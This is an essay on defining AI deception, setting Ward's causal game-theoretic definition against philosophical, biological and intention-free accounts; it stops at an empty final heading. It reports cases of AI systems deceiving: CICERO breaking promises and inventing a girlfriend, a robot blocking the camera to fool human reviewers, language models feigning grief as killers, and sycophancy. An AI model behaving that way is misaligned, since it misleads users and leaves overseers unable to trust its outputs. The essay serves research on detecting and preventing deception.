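# Francis Rhys Ward's causal definition of deception compared with other accounts of AI deception and honesty

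## What philosophers mean by lying and deceiving

Francis Rhys Ward, an AI safety researcher, and several co-authors have defined deception by an AI system in terms of what the system intends and believes. Under their definition, a machine must intend to mislead someone to count as deceiving them, a requirement that others dispute. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an item is in stock when it isn't, and the customer makes a wasted journey. For Ward, this is not enough to establish deception, because the chatbot may have made an error. Other researchers have proposed standards that a system can breach without intending anything, partly because people disagree about whether such systems have intentions and how anyone would find out.

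An intention-based definition of deception requires the deceiver to intend something by the act, while an intention-free definition requires no intention. Philosophers writing about people have mostly used intention-based definitions, and biologists writing about animals have mostly used intention-free ones. AI researchers draw on both literatures.

### The traditional definitions

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon finds no definition of lying that everyone accepts. Under the most widely accepted definition, which he calls traditional, a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. She must make a statement, either in words or with another conventional sign such as a nod.

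On the traditional definition, a lie need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he names the cemetery to mislead the guards. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied under this definition, although his answer was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was. A lie also does not have to be believed. A child who falsely tells a parent that she has no homework has lied even if the parent does not believe her.

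On the traditional definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to hold a false belief, which the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "convince", so someone who fools nobody has only tried to deceive. Unlike lying, deceiving does not require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

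A true statement can also deceive. In one example Mahon reports, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but Mary went out with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino this week, Mary has deceived him without lying.

The word "intentionally" keeps honest mistakes out of the definition. Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. By that definition, a woman who wrongly thinks there is no talk on Friday, and tells a colleague so, deceives him. So does a white object that looks red in a certain light. Many philosophers reject these results and hold that deceiving is always intentional. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or not. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and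 Thomas Feehan (1977), accept that people can deceive without intending to. Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a person also deceives by making someone lose a true belief, by keeping someone from acquiring one, or merely by letting either happen.

Mahon disagrees with that extension. Someone who hides part of a newspaper so that a reader won't learn of a distant earthquake leaves the reader ignorant rather than mistaken. The disagreement matters for AI systems because it affects whether leaving out a relevant fact can count as deception when the user forms no false belief.

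Philosophers also disagree about how the deceiver must cause the false belief. Mahon's definition requires the deceiver to produce evidence for the belief, so it does not count a surgeon who operates on a man's brain to make him believe in vampires as deceiving him. The philosopher Thomas Carson allows a definition under which intentionally causing the false belief by any means is enough. In his review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon conceded that the brain operation should at least be considered as a possible case of deception.

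### Lying without trying to deceive

Carson rejects the traditional definition of lying, which makes every lie an attempt to deceive. He imagines a witness to a murder who falsely testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he fears that the defendant will otherwise kill him. To save his life, the witness needs only to give this testimony, and he does not intend anyone to believe it. Carson still counts the testimony as a lie because the witness warrants its truth, meaning that he promises or guarantees, openly or by implication, that what he says is so. But Carson also holds that to warrant a statement is to invite others to believe it. Mahon objects in a review that it is hard to see how the witness can invite the jury to believe him without intending that they do.

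Roy Sorensen goes further by including what he calls bald-faced lies, which are statements that are plainly false to both speaker and hearer. For example, a maestro's servant tells an unwelcome caller, who can hear the piano over the telephone, that he is only dusting the keys. Sorensen argues that Carson's account does not cover such a case, because nobody can guarantee the truth of what everyone present knows to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his own definition, "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe." To count as an assertion, a statement needs only what he calls narrow plausibility, meaning that someone who knew nothing except the statement itself might believe it.

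Critics reply that the servant asserts nothing, since he neither expresses a belief nor tries to affect one, and Carson complains that Sorensen never fully defines assertion. The dispute is unsettled, but if Carson and Sorensen are right, proof that a speaker asserted what it did not believe would show that it lied but would not show whether it was trying to deceive anybody.

### What the deceiver has to believe

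Definitions of deceiving also differ over what the deceiver must believe. Mahon requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief she causes is false. Carson offers a looser wording, which requires only that the belief is false and that the deceiver does not believe it to be true. The two wordings differ when someone has no belief either way. In an example from Mahon's entry, Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out not to be. Michael has deceived her about the bridge on Carson's wording, but not on Mahon's. Mahon does not find the example compelling. Carson does not insist on the looser wording either, since his book sets out definitions in pairs and leaves the choice open.

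Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* made the speaker who does not care about the truth a familiar figure in philosophy. Stokke and Fallis (2025) point out in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* that Frankfurt insisted such a speaker is not the same as a liar. Suppose a car dealer who has never looked at a car's brakes tells a buyer that they are sound in order to close the sale, and the brakes are faulty. Because the dealer has no belief about the brakes, he has not deceived the buyer about them on Mahon's wording, but he has on Carson's.

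The dealer may still count as a deceiver under Mahon's stricter wording. The buyer probably also comes to believe that the dealer has grounds for what he says, and the dealer knows that he has none. If he meant to create that impression, he has deceived the buyer about his own knowledge. But this verdict depends on the dealer having beliefs about his own ignorance and about what the buyer will infer from his confidence. Such beliefs are easy to attribute to a car dealer, whereas for a machine we would have to establish more beliefs than are required by Carson's wording, which Ward uses.

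However, Carson's condition is about whether the deceiver lacks a belief, not whether he is indifferent to the truth. A dealer who believes the brakes are sound deceives nobody about them under either wording, even if he would have praised them anyway.

Honesty, in the narrow sense, is saying only what one believes, while truthfulness is saying only what is true, whatever one believes. Sartre's prisoner was truthful but dishonest when he named the cemetery, because he thought Gris was at the cousins' house. Sending the guards to that house would have been honest but not truthful. Mahon uses "truthful" differently, for a statement the speaker believes, which is honesty in the sense given here. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* likewise separates the truth of a statement from its truthfulness. It also treats honesty as a virtue that includes a principled reluctance to deceive,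 which is more than the narrow sense demands. Mary's answer about Valentino was both honest in the narrow sense and truthful, yet it could still deceive John. Some AI researchers nonetheless prefer truthfulness as a standard, because an assessor can check a statement against the facts without first settling what the system believes.

### Deception in animals

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a call named a hiccup when they notice a snake or a wild cat. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when there is no predator but a dominant monkey controls a patch of food. Listeners sometimes flee up into the canopy, and the caller gets to the food. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) compared false alarms, recorded mostly around platforms baited with banana, with calls set off by model predators.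 They found minimal acoustic differences at best. When they played both to monkeys that were not competing for food, the false alarms drew antipredator reactions at the same rate as the real ones.

Wheeler and Hammerschmidt call the false alarms functionally deceptive, meaning that the monkey uses the signal where the listener's usual response works against the listener. They add that the term implies no intent to deceive. According to Kenton, Everitt and colleagues in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), the biologist Marc Hauser distinguished intentional from functional deception in 1996. In intentional deception, the agent that sends the message or acts must intend the target to form a false belief. Functional deception requires neither intention nor belief. Kenton and colleagues adopt the functional sense for AI, where they consider intent difficult to ascribe.

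Hauser's later chapter *Minding the behaviour of deception* (1997) distinguishes deceptive behaviour from a mental capacity for deception, and illustrates the capacity with Cyrano de Bergerac. Cyrano supplies another man with love speeches for Roxanne, using his knowledge of what each of them believes and wants. The capuchins' calls can mislead whether or not the caller understands what others believe or want.

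A definition of deception that does not require intention needs another way to distinguish deception from accident. Most biologists use benefit to the signaller as the criterion, a choice Fallis and Lewis defend in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. The traditional definition excludes some fireflies and butterflies that have evolved to mislead their predators or prey, because these animals lack the necessary intentions. If a signaller benefits from misleading others, natural selection or a similar process will reinforce the signal, so the target is not misled by accident.

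Such a definition also needs an account of "misleading" that works for creatures without beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. Fallis and Lewis think this is too broad. They imagine a species with three equally common types of female, two of which send the same signal. A male who receives that signal should raise his probability for each of the two types from one third to one half. Because the female belongs to only one of them, Skyrms's definition counts the signal as misleading, even though it accurately indicates that she is one of the two.

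Artiga and Paternotte (2017) propose two tests for choosing between such different kinds of definition in *Deception*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2018. A definition must separate deception from mere error. It should also, where possible, fit the cases that scientists and ordinary speakers already call deception. A definition that fails to fit them implies that most researchers are confused about their own subject, which Artiga and Paternotte find implausible. They also point out that observers often cannot tell whether a monkey acts intentionally, so a definition that depends on intention will leave its behaviour unclassified.

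The traditional definition excludes the firefly because it requires intention, but without that requirement it would count an innocent mistake as deception. Requiring that the signaller benefit would avoid both problems, but Artiga and Paternotte argue that this excludes real cases too, since people sometimes tell white lies to their own disadvantage. They found no animals in nature that deceive without benefiting, so they invented examples, such as a caller that endangers itself by giving a slightly wrong alarm that still saves its relatives. Fallis and Lewis reply that the caller's genes benefit in that case. They concede that some human deceivers gain nothing, but defend the benefit requirement because it fits the vast majority of human deception.

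Artiga and Paternotte's own proposal replaces benefit with function, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, and a screwdriver's function is to drive screws because a designer intended it for that. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. A capuchin that mistakes a harmless movement for a predator and sounds the alarm misinforms its group but does not deceive it, because neither natural selection nor the caller's intention gave that call the function of misinforming. The account does not require intention, but intention can give human behaviour a deceptive function, just as natural selection can give one to a firefly's flash.

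## Ward's definition: intention, belief and a false belief caused

Ward's first definition of deception, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), did not mention anyone's beliefs or intentions. It followed Kenton and colleagues in defining an incentive to deceive. Roughly, a player has this incentive when its best strategy changes another player's decision, that influence would vanish if the other player could see some hidden fact, and the other player would then decide differently.

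The 2022 definition covers deception as a side effect. In one example, an AI system is rewarded for predicting a diamond's exact location and reports coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, so the operator cannot tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The system gains nothing from the operator's ignorance, but under the definition it still has an incentive to deceive. Ward and his co-authors considered this generality both a strength and a weakness, and planned to separate intentional from unintentional deception in later work.

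*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, a three-page extended abstract by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), formalises Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Ward also co-wrote a longer paper that year, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The account below is based on the abstract and Ward's other papers from 2022 to 2024.

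### Games as causal graphs

A structural causal game is a diagram in which chance variables represent facts about the environment, decision variables represent the agents' choices, and utility variables represent their payoffs. Solid arrows show which variables affect which, and dotted arrows show what an agent observes before deciding. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives a decision for everything it might observe, and chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

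One can change a single arrow or variable in such a graph and work out what the agents would do instead. Ward's tests for belief and intention both use this method.

The abstract's main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows its type. It either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing.

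In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. Given the target's policy, the payoffs are:

| Signaller's type | Signaller's action | Target's response | Signaller's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

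A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. Since both types defend, seeing a signaller defend tells the target nothing about its type, and the probability that it is strong remains 0.9. The target's expected payoff is 0.9 if it does not attack and 0.1 if it does, so its best reply is not to attack.

### The three conditions

Under the 2023 definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition when:

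1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

On Ward's test, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. To apply the test, one adds an arrow that lets the agent observe whether the proposition is true, then compares its decisions with and without the arrow. In the war game, the proposition is that the signaller is strong. A target that could see the signaller's type would attack only weak signallers. In equilibrium, the target does not attack a signaller who defends, just as if it knew the signaller was strong. It therefore believes the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

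Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, and some distinguish it from belief. The target is only 90% sure that the signaller is strong, but it acts as though it were certain. With these payoffs, it would act the same way at any probability above one half. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might capture deception more precisely.

In Ward's definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a fuller version in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been certain to cause the outcome.

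For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money without a fire, he would no longer want to start one, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. The definition excludes what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects like this one. The system that reports the diamond's coordinates also does not intend to mislead its operator, because the operator's guess has no effect on the system's reward.

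In the war game, the same test compares the signaller's policy with an honest one, which defends when strong and retreats when weak. Always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2). The honest policy earns 2.8, because the target attacks when the signaller retreats. But if the target never attacked, the honest policy would earn 3, and the signaller would have no reason to hide its weakness. It defends when weak in order to prevent an attack, so the first condition holds.

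The 2024 paper generalises this comparison to agents with several reasons for acting. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but none of these benefits alone would persuade her to give. The definition counts the three outcomes together as her reason, but excludes any outcome that is unnecessary to the comparison, such as her subscription to the charity's newsletter.

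The third condition also holds in the war game. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong, and it fails the second part of the belief test. All three conditions therefore hold when the signaller is weak, but there is no deception when it is strong, because the target's belief is then true.

Oddly, this use of the belief test implies that even a strong signaller, which can observe its own strength, does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended anyway. Applied strictly, Ward's test also implies that the car dealer who believes faulty brakes are sound, but would have praised them anyway, does not believe what he says. By Ward's definition, he therefore deceives the buyer if he says it to win the sale. The abstract does not discuss such a speaker, but its formal definition seems to cover some people indifferent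 to the truth whom Carson's wording excludes.

The conditions are precise enough for a computer to check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote an algorithm that searches every possible setting of a small game for one in which all the conditions hold. They used it to reject deceptive policies during training, and compared this with removing the signaller's influence on the target during training. Both methods produced an honest signaller in the war game. In a second game, the signaller could earn a payoff only by influencing the target's bet on a hidden number. Removing that influence left the signaller with nothing to learn from, but the check let it learn the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues caution that checking every setting may be impractical in larger games.

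### Accidents and honest mistakes

The first and third conditions exclude different kinds of error. In one example, a submarine must tell another where a minefield is. It sends the correct location, but noise corrupts the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The belief is false and the sender does not share it, so the second and third conditions hold, and only the first can exclude the case. The sender wants to influence the other submarine's course, but under the 2023 definition, an agent that influences a decision intends only the decision's best possible outcome for that agent. Here the best outcome is a course that avoids the mines, and the noisy message leads the other submarine to take a different course.

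In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate believes a ball was in, calls it in, and is wrong. The umpire wants the player to accept the call and intentionally causes a false belief. But he would have called the ball out if he had known it was out, so he believes his own call and the third condition is not met. The same is true of the shop's chatbot if it would have answered differently had it known the item was sold out.

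### Causing a decision without causing the belief

Ward and colleagues explain the submarine case by pointing out that the sender does not intend to cause the other submarine's false belief. However, their first condition mentions only the target's decision. This makes no difference in the war game, because the signaller can influence the target's decision only through the target's belief about the signaller's strength. In other situations, an agent may influence a decision in some other way.

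Suppose a manufacturer has wrongly labelled a coat as wool. A customer will buy it only if she thinks it is wool and gets a discount. A shop assistant who knows the label is wrong offers her the discount, and she buys the coat. The assistant intends to bring about the purchase, the customer has a false belief, and the assistant does not share it. All three conditions hold, even though the assistant did not cause the false belief.

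This example, which is not Ward's, suggests that the rest of the definition does not close the gap. The second condition requires the target to have a false belief without requiring the signaller to have caused it, and the third concerns only what the signaller believes. The formal definition is therefore broader than the wording it is meant to capture.

One possible repair is to apply the intention test to the belief as well as the decision. The assistant would still offer the discount if the customer were certain to think the coat was wool anyway, so he does not intend her to have that belief. A weak signaller in the war game would still count as intending the target to think it strong, because it would have no reason to defend if the target were certain to think so anyway. The 2022 definition already guarded against cases like the coat by requiring the signaller's influence to disappear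 once the target could see the hidden fact. A customer who could see what each coat was made of would still respond to a discount on the wool ones.

### Mental states and behavioural tests

Ward's definition refers to mental states, an intention and beliefs, but its tests for them are behavioural. Ward and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the contentious question of whether AI systems have a theory of mind. In principle, the definition equates having a belief with acting in the right way, rather than treating the action only as evidence of the belief. Yet Ward and colleagues also warn that it may not be possible to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour, which suggests that they take these states to be something more than behaviour.

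Later papers disagree about how to classify Ward's definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call it functional and "behavioral rather than mentalistic" because researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs and observing the system's behavior. They still include intention when they state the definition.

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) cite Ward's 2023 work and Park and colleagues for their working definition of deception. They chose this definition partly because it does not mention the deceiver's intent. That would fit Ward's 2022 definition, but the 2023 abstract gives intention as the first condition.

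Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, cite Ward for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that identifying such deception requires claims about the system's internal beliefs and goals.

The word "functional" probably adds to the confusion. Kenton and colleagues, and Ward in 2022, used it for definitions that do not refer to beliefs or intentions. In the 2023 abstract, it describes a definition that refers to both but explains them in terms of behaviour. Starace and colleagues are therefore right about how to test for deception under Ward's definition, and Smith and colleagues are right that the definition requires intent.

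The distinction affects how we classify a language model that repeats a common misconception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that produces a falsehood because its training made that falsehood likely from one that chooses the falsehood because it will mislead someone. Both might produce the same sentence, but only the second would meet Ward's first condition.

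### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The 2024 paper separates an agent's intention from the evidence for it. Subjective intention depends on how the agent understands the situation. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

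We usually cannot examine an AI system's understanding of the world directly, but we can make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it has what Ward and colleagues call behavioural intention. They prove that subjective and behavioural intention coincide under two assumptions. First, the agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a best policy however we change its environment. Second, it must depart from the alternative policy only if doing so gives it strictly more utility.

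The first assumption lets us infer why an agent chose a policy from a change in its behaviour. If an optimal agent switches to another policy once an outcome is certain, the new policy must now be at least as good as the original, so securing the outcome was part of the reason to choose the original. Without the second assumption, an agent that finds both policies equally good once the outcome is certain might keep the original, and the test would miss its intention.

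Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them.

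Ward and colleagues then tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

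In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The authors suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. The mention may instead have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than make the outcome certain, so the change in behaviour is poor evidence of the original intention.

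These were demonstrations with individual prompts, and none tested for deception. The authors argue that GPT-4 is approximately robustly optimal because it adapts to many tasks and situations, but they acknowledge that how far this assumption holds for language models is unclear.

### From single prompts to benchmarks

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the intention test into multiple-choice benchmarks. Each question described a situation and offered several responses. A second version made the outcome of the model's chosen response certain. For example, if a model advised a user with a headache to take a painkiller, the second version might state that the user had already taken one. The model counted as intending to help if it chose a helpful response the first time and a different helpful response the second time. Larger models generally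 scored higher, and GPT-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score.

Another benchmark tested whether models would intend something unethical as a means to a goal. In one question, the model had to get the user a better job when the only suitable job was held by the user's superior, and it could suggest spreading rumours about that person. A second version did not limit the user to the superior's job. To count as intending the unethical outcome, a model had to choose the rumours only when they were needed. No model did this consistently. Two of the smaller Llama chat models typically chose the unethical option in both versions, and because their behaviour did not change, they did not count as intending the outcome. A low score therefore does not show that a model behaves well.

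To assess belief, Ward and colleagues used the models' answers to questions instead of the test from the war game. They checked whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". Many models answered accurately and consistently, but Ward and colleagues caution that multiple-choice questions give only a narrow view of a model's beliefs.

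This measure would be hard to use with Ward's definition of deception. If we take a model's answers as its beliefs, a model that lies consistently will appear to believe its lies, and the third condition will fail. The war game avoids this problem because we infer the signaller's beliefs from whether its actions depend on the facts.

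## Three standards that do not depend on intention

Between 2021 and 2024, three groups of researchers proposed standards for AI systems that do not require establishing what a system intends. One group asks whether the system benefits from the listener's mistake, another whether it systematically misleads people, and a third whether it should have recognised that its statement was probably false. They were writing about language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some of their reasons reflect how little anyone could say about those models' beliefs.

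### Benefit in place of intent

Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, were concerned with deception that a language system learns in training without any human planning it. They left out intent partly because researchers in 2021 did not know how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something. Asking the system what it intended would not resolve this, since nobody would know whether to trust its answer.

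Instead, they adapted a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki had written for animal signals. On the adapted version, a signaller deceives when:

1. a receiver registers a signal, or the absence of one;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning;
3. what the signal usually means is not true on this occasion.

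An untrue signal that gains the AI system nothing is an error, not deception. Kenton and colleagues think this distinction is useful because developers cannot remove every error but can change what a system gains from. Biologists have to estimate benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. Developers choose the objective they train a system on, so they can check whether the receiver's response led to a higher reward or a lower prediction error.

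Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly says an item is in stock. If its developers reward it for bringing customers into the shop, the answer benefits the chatbot and counts as deception. If they reward it only for accurate answers about stock, the same answer is an error. Taken literally, the conditions also cover a single lucky mistake that raises the reward. Kenton and colleagues probably did not want this, because in discussing manipulation they explain that the benefit condition should capture systematic behaviour that the objective encourages.

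They also allow benefit to be judged by the mesa-objective, the goal a trained model actually pursues, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Observers would infer this goal from how the model behaves in situations unlike its training, much as Ward infers intention from behaviour. This second reading therefore brings back some of the difficulty that the definition was supposed to avoid.

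Searcy and Nowicki did not count withheld signals as deceptive. Biologists had mostly applied the idea of deception by withholding to cooperative situations, while studies of animal signals usually concern aggression or mate choice, where nobody expects cooperation. Kenton and colleagues added withheld signals to the definition because people do expect an AI system to cooperate with them. Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition also covers omissions, even when a system denies someone access to information that the system itself lacks.

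White lies also count as deception, because the conditions do not mention whether the receiver is better off. Kenton and colleagues would rather know about an untrue statement even when it helps the receiver. The system must still gain something, so a kind falsehood that earns it no reward is only an error.

Tom Everitt co-wrote both this 2021 paper and, with Ward, the later *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The earlier paper contrasted intent, which nobody could formalise, with incentives, which researchers could already read from a causal diagram. In the later paper, Ward and colleagues proved that the same conditions on a diagram apply to intention and to one such incentive: the agent's decision must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must be able to influence the agent's payoff. They also objected that it is unclear what researchers mean when they avoid the word "intention"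 by writing that a system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive.

Everitt therefore helped supply the kind of definition that he and his co-authors had found missing in 2021. Having that definition weakens one reason for leaving intent out, but not the other, which is that people may be unable to tell whether a particular system has intentions.

### False beliefs in a regular pattern

In their survey *AI Deception* (2023; published in *Patterns*, May 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They are mainly interested in risk, so they ask whether a system's behaviour would count as deceptive in a human.

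Park and colleagues' best-known evidence concerns CICERO, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may break them. Meta trained CICERO on dialogue selected for truthfulness, and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Its developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to, but Park and colleagues disagreed after examining transcripts of its games.

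In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because the plan with Germany came first, a later change of mind cannot explain the broken promise. In a second, weaker example, CICERO may have changed its mind after making the agreement. It agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed that Germany join it in attacking England. On another occasion, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

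These exchanges show that CICERO misled players despite Meta's precautions, but we can't infer from selected examples how often it did so. The North Sea promise also doesn't show that we need an intention-free definition. Park and colleagues describe it as a commitment that CICERO never intended to keep, so it may well count as deception on an intention-based definition too.

Their definition matters more when a system shows little sign of planning. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. According to Park and colleagues, the robot was not explicitly aware of the reviewers. It still regularly misled them, and it was rewarded when they were fooled.

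The definition also covers statements that are not false. In *Hoodwinked*, a text game in which one player secretly kills the others, language models playing the killer often expressed sadness about their victims. This made the other players less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues think it is reasonable to call such behaviour deceptive when it consistently causes false beliefs that serve the agent's goals.

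More controversially, they include sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The models tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, such as supporting gun control when the user was a Democrat. Larger models did this more. But an opinion about gun control is not clearly false, so the experiment is better evidence that models adapt to their users than that they cause false beliefs.

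Park and colleagues also include imitation. A language model learns to predict text written by people, so it may repeat their misconceptions, for example that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count these errors as deception because they are systematic and the model's objective is to predict the text rather than to find the truth. They acknowledge that some readers will disagree because the model may not "know" that it is misleading anyone, but reply that all these behaviours create connected risks and call for similar remedies. One proposed remedy is an "AI lie detector", which compares a model's output with its internal representation of the truth. It could expose a sycophantic model that represents the correct answer, but not a model that has absorbed the misconception.

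In an appendix, Park and colleagues defend applying the word "deception" to AI systems. They first argue that their definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals. Observers can check whether the system regularly leaves people with false beliefs and whether this promotes some outcome other than the truth. Someone who thinks that language models only play roles can still ask whether those roles are deceptive. Even if models predict words without understanding them, people can still distinguish the predictions that mislead from those that don't.

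Park and colleagues then argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals anyway. They describe functionalism as the dominant view in philosophy and cognitive science. According to functionalism, a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. On one version, a system believes a claim if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the claim were true. Park and colleagues suggest that goals help explain CICERO's story about a girlfriend, because it was building trust in order to win. They concede that other functionalists also require mental representations with special features, which AI systems may lack.

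The version based on action resembles Ward's belief test, though Park and colleagues do not make the comparison. If they are right about that version, some of their examples could also meet an intention-based definition, but their own definition does not depend on whether they are right.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI lie as a falsehood strategically chosen because it serves the speaker, by a process that gives little or no weight to truth. This differs from the usual definition of human lying because it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to many AI systems, and because the harm does not depend on whether the system believes what it says. GPT-3 often produced falsehoods, but most did little damage because nothing had selected them to be believable or to achieve a purpose.

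A footnote gives a more precise version. We imagine many similar situations in which the facts were different, or the speaker or its developer had learned different things. If the statement is a lie, what the speaker says across these situations depends closely on what benefits the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. Evans and colleagues point out that people with self-serving biases show a weaker form of this pattern without deliberately deceiving anyone.

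The standard they propose is broader than a ban on lies. It requires AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators do not always know whether a statement is false, so they judge whether it is too likely to be. The system does not always know either, so it breaches the standard only if it could feasibly have recognised that likelihood.

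To decide this, evaluators consider what information the system had, how well AI of the time understood the subject, and how much certainty the context demands. They ignore why the system made the statement. If the shop's chatbot could see an accurate stock list and still gave the wrong answer, it was probably negligent. It was not negligent if the list was wrong and came from a supplier it had good reason to trust. If the shop had given it misleading information, the shop could be held responsible under Evans and colleagues' standard.

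A system can avoid negligence by declining to answer or expressing uncertainty. Evans and colleagues would allow it to suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They want penalties to rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood. They acknowledge that political interests might capture the institutions that judge what is true.

The standard does not directly forbid misleading truths, such as Mary's answer about Valentino's illness. Evans and colleagues propose to address these with truthfulness amplification, which means asking a truthful system follow-up questions about its own statements. If Mary were such a system, John could ask whether a trusted third party would consider her answer misleading. She would reveal the trick by answering "yes" and commit a negligent falsehood by answering "no". Users could also ask whether they would change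 their minds after researching the subject for a day.

Evans and colleagues imagine independent auditors with a public record of judging whether conversations were misleading. A system could then predict the auditors' verdict, and evaluators could check its prediction. Its answers to questions about its motives, such as whether it chose a statement to persuade, are harder to check without tools for inspecting its internal workings. The method also relies on users asking such questions, systems being able and willing to answer, and people distrusting systems that refuse.

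### Why not require honesty?

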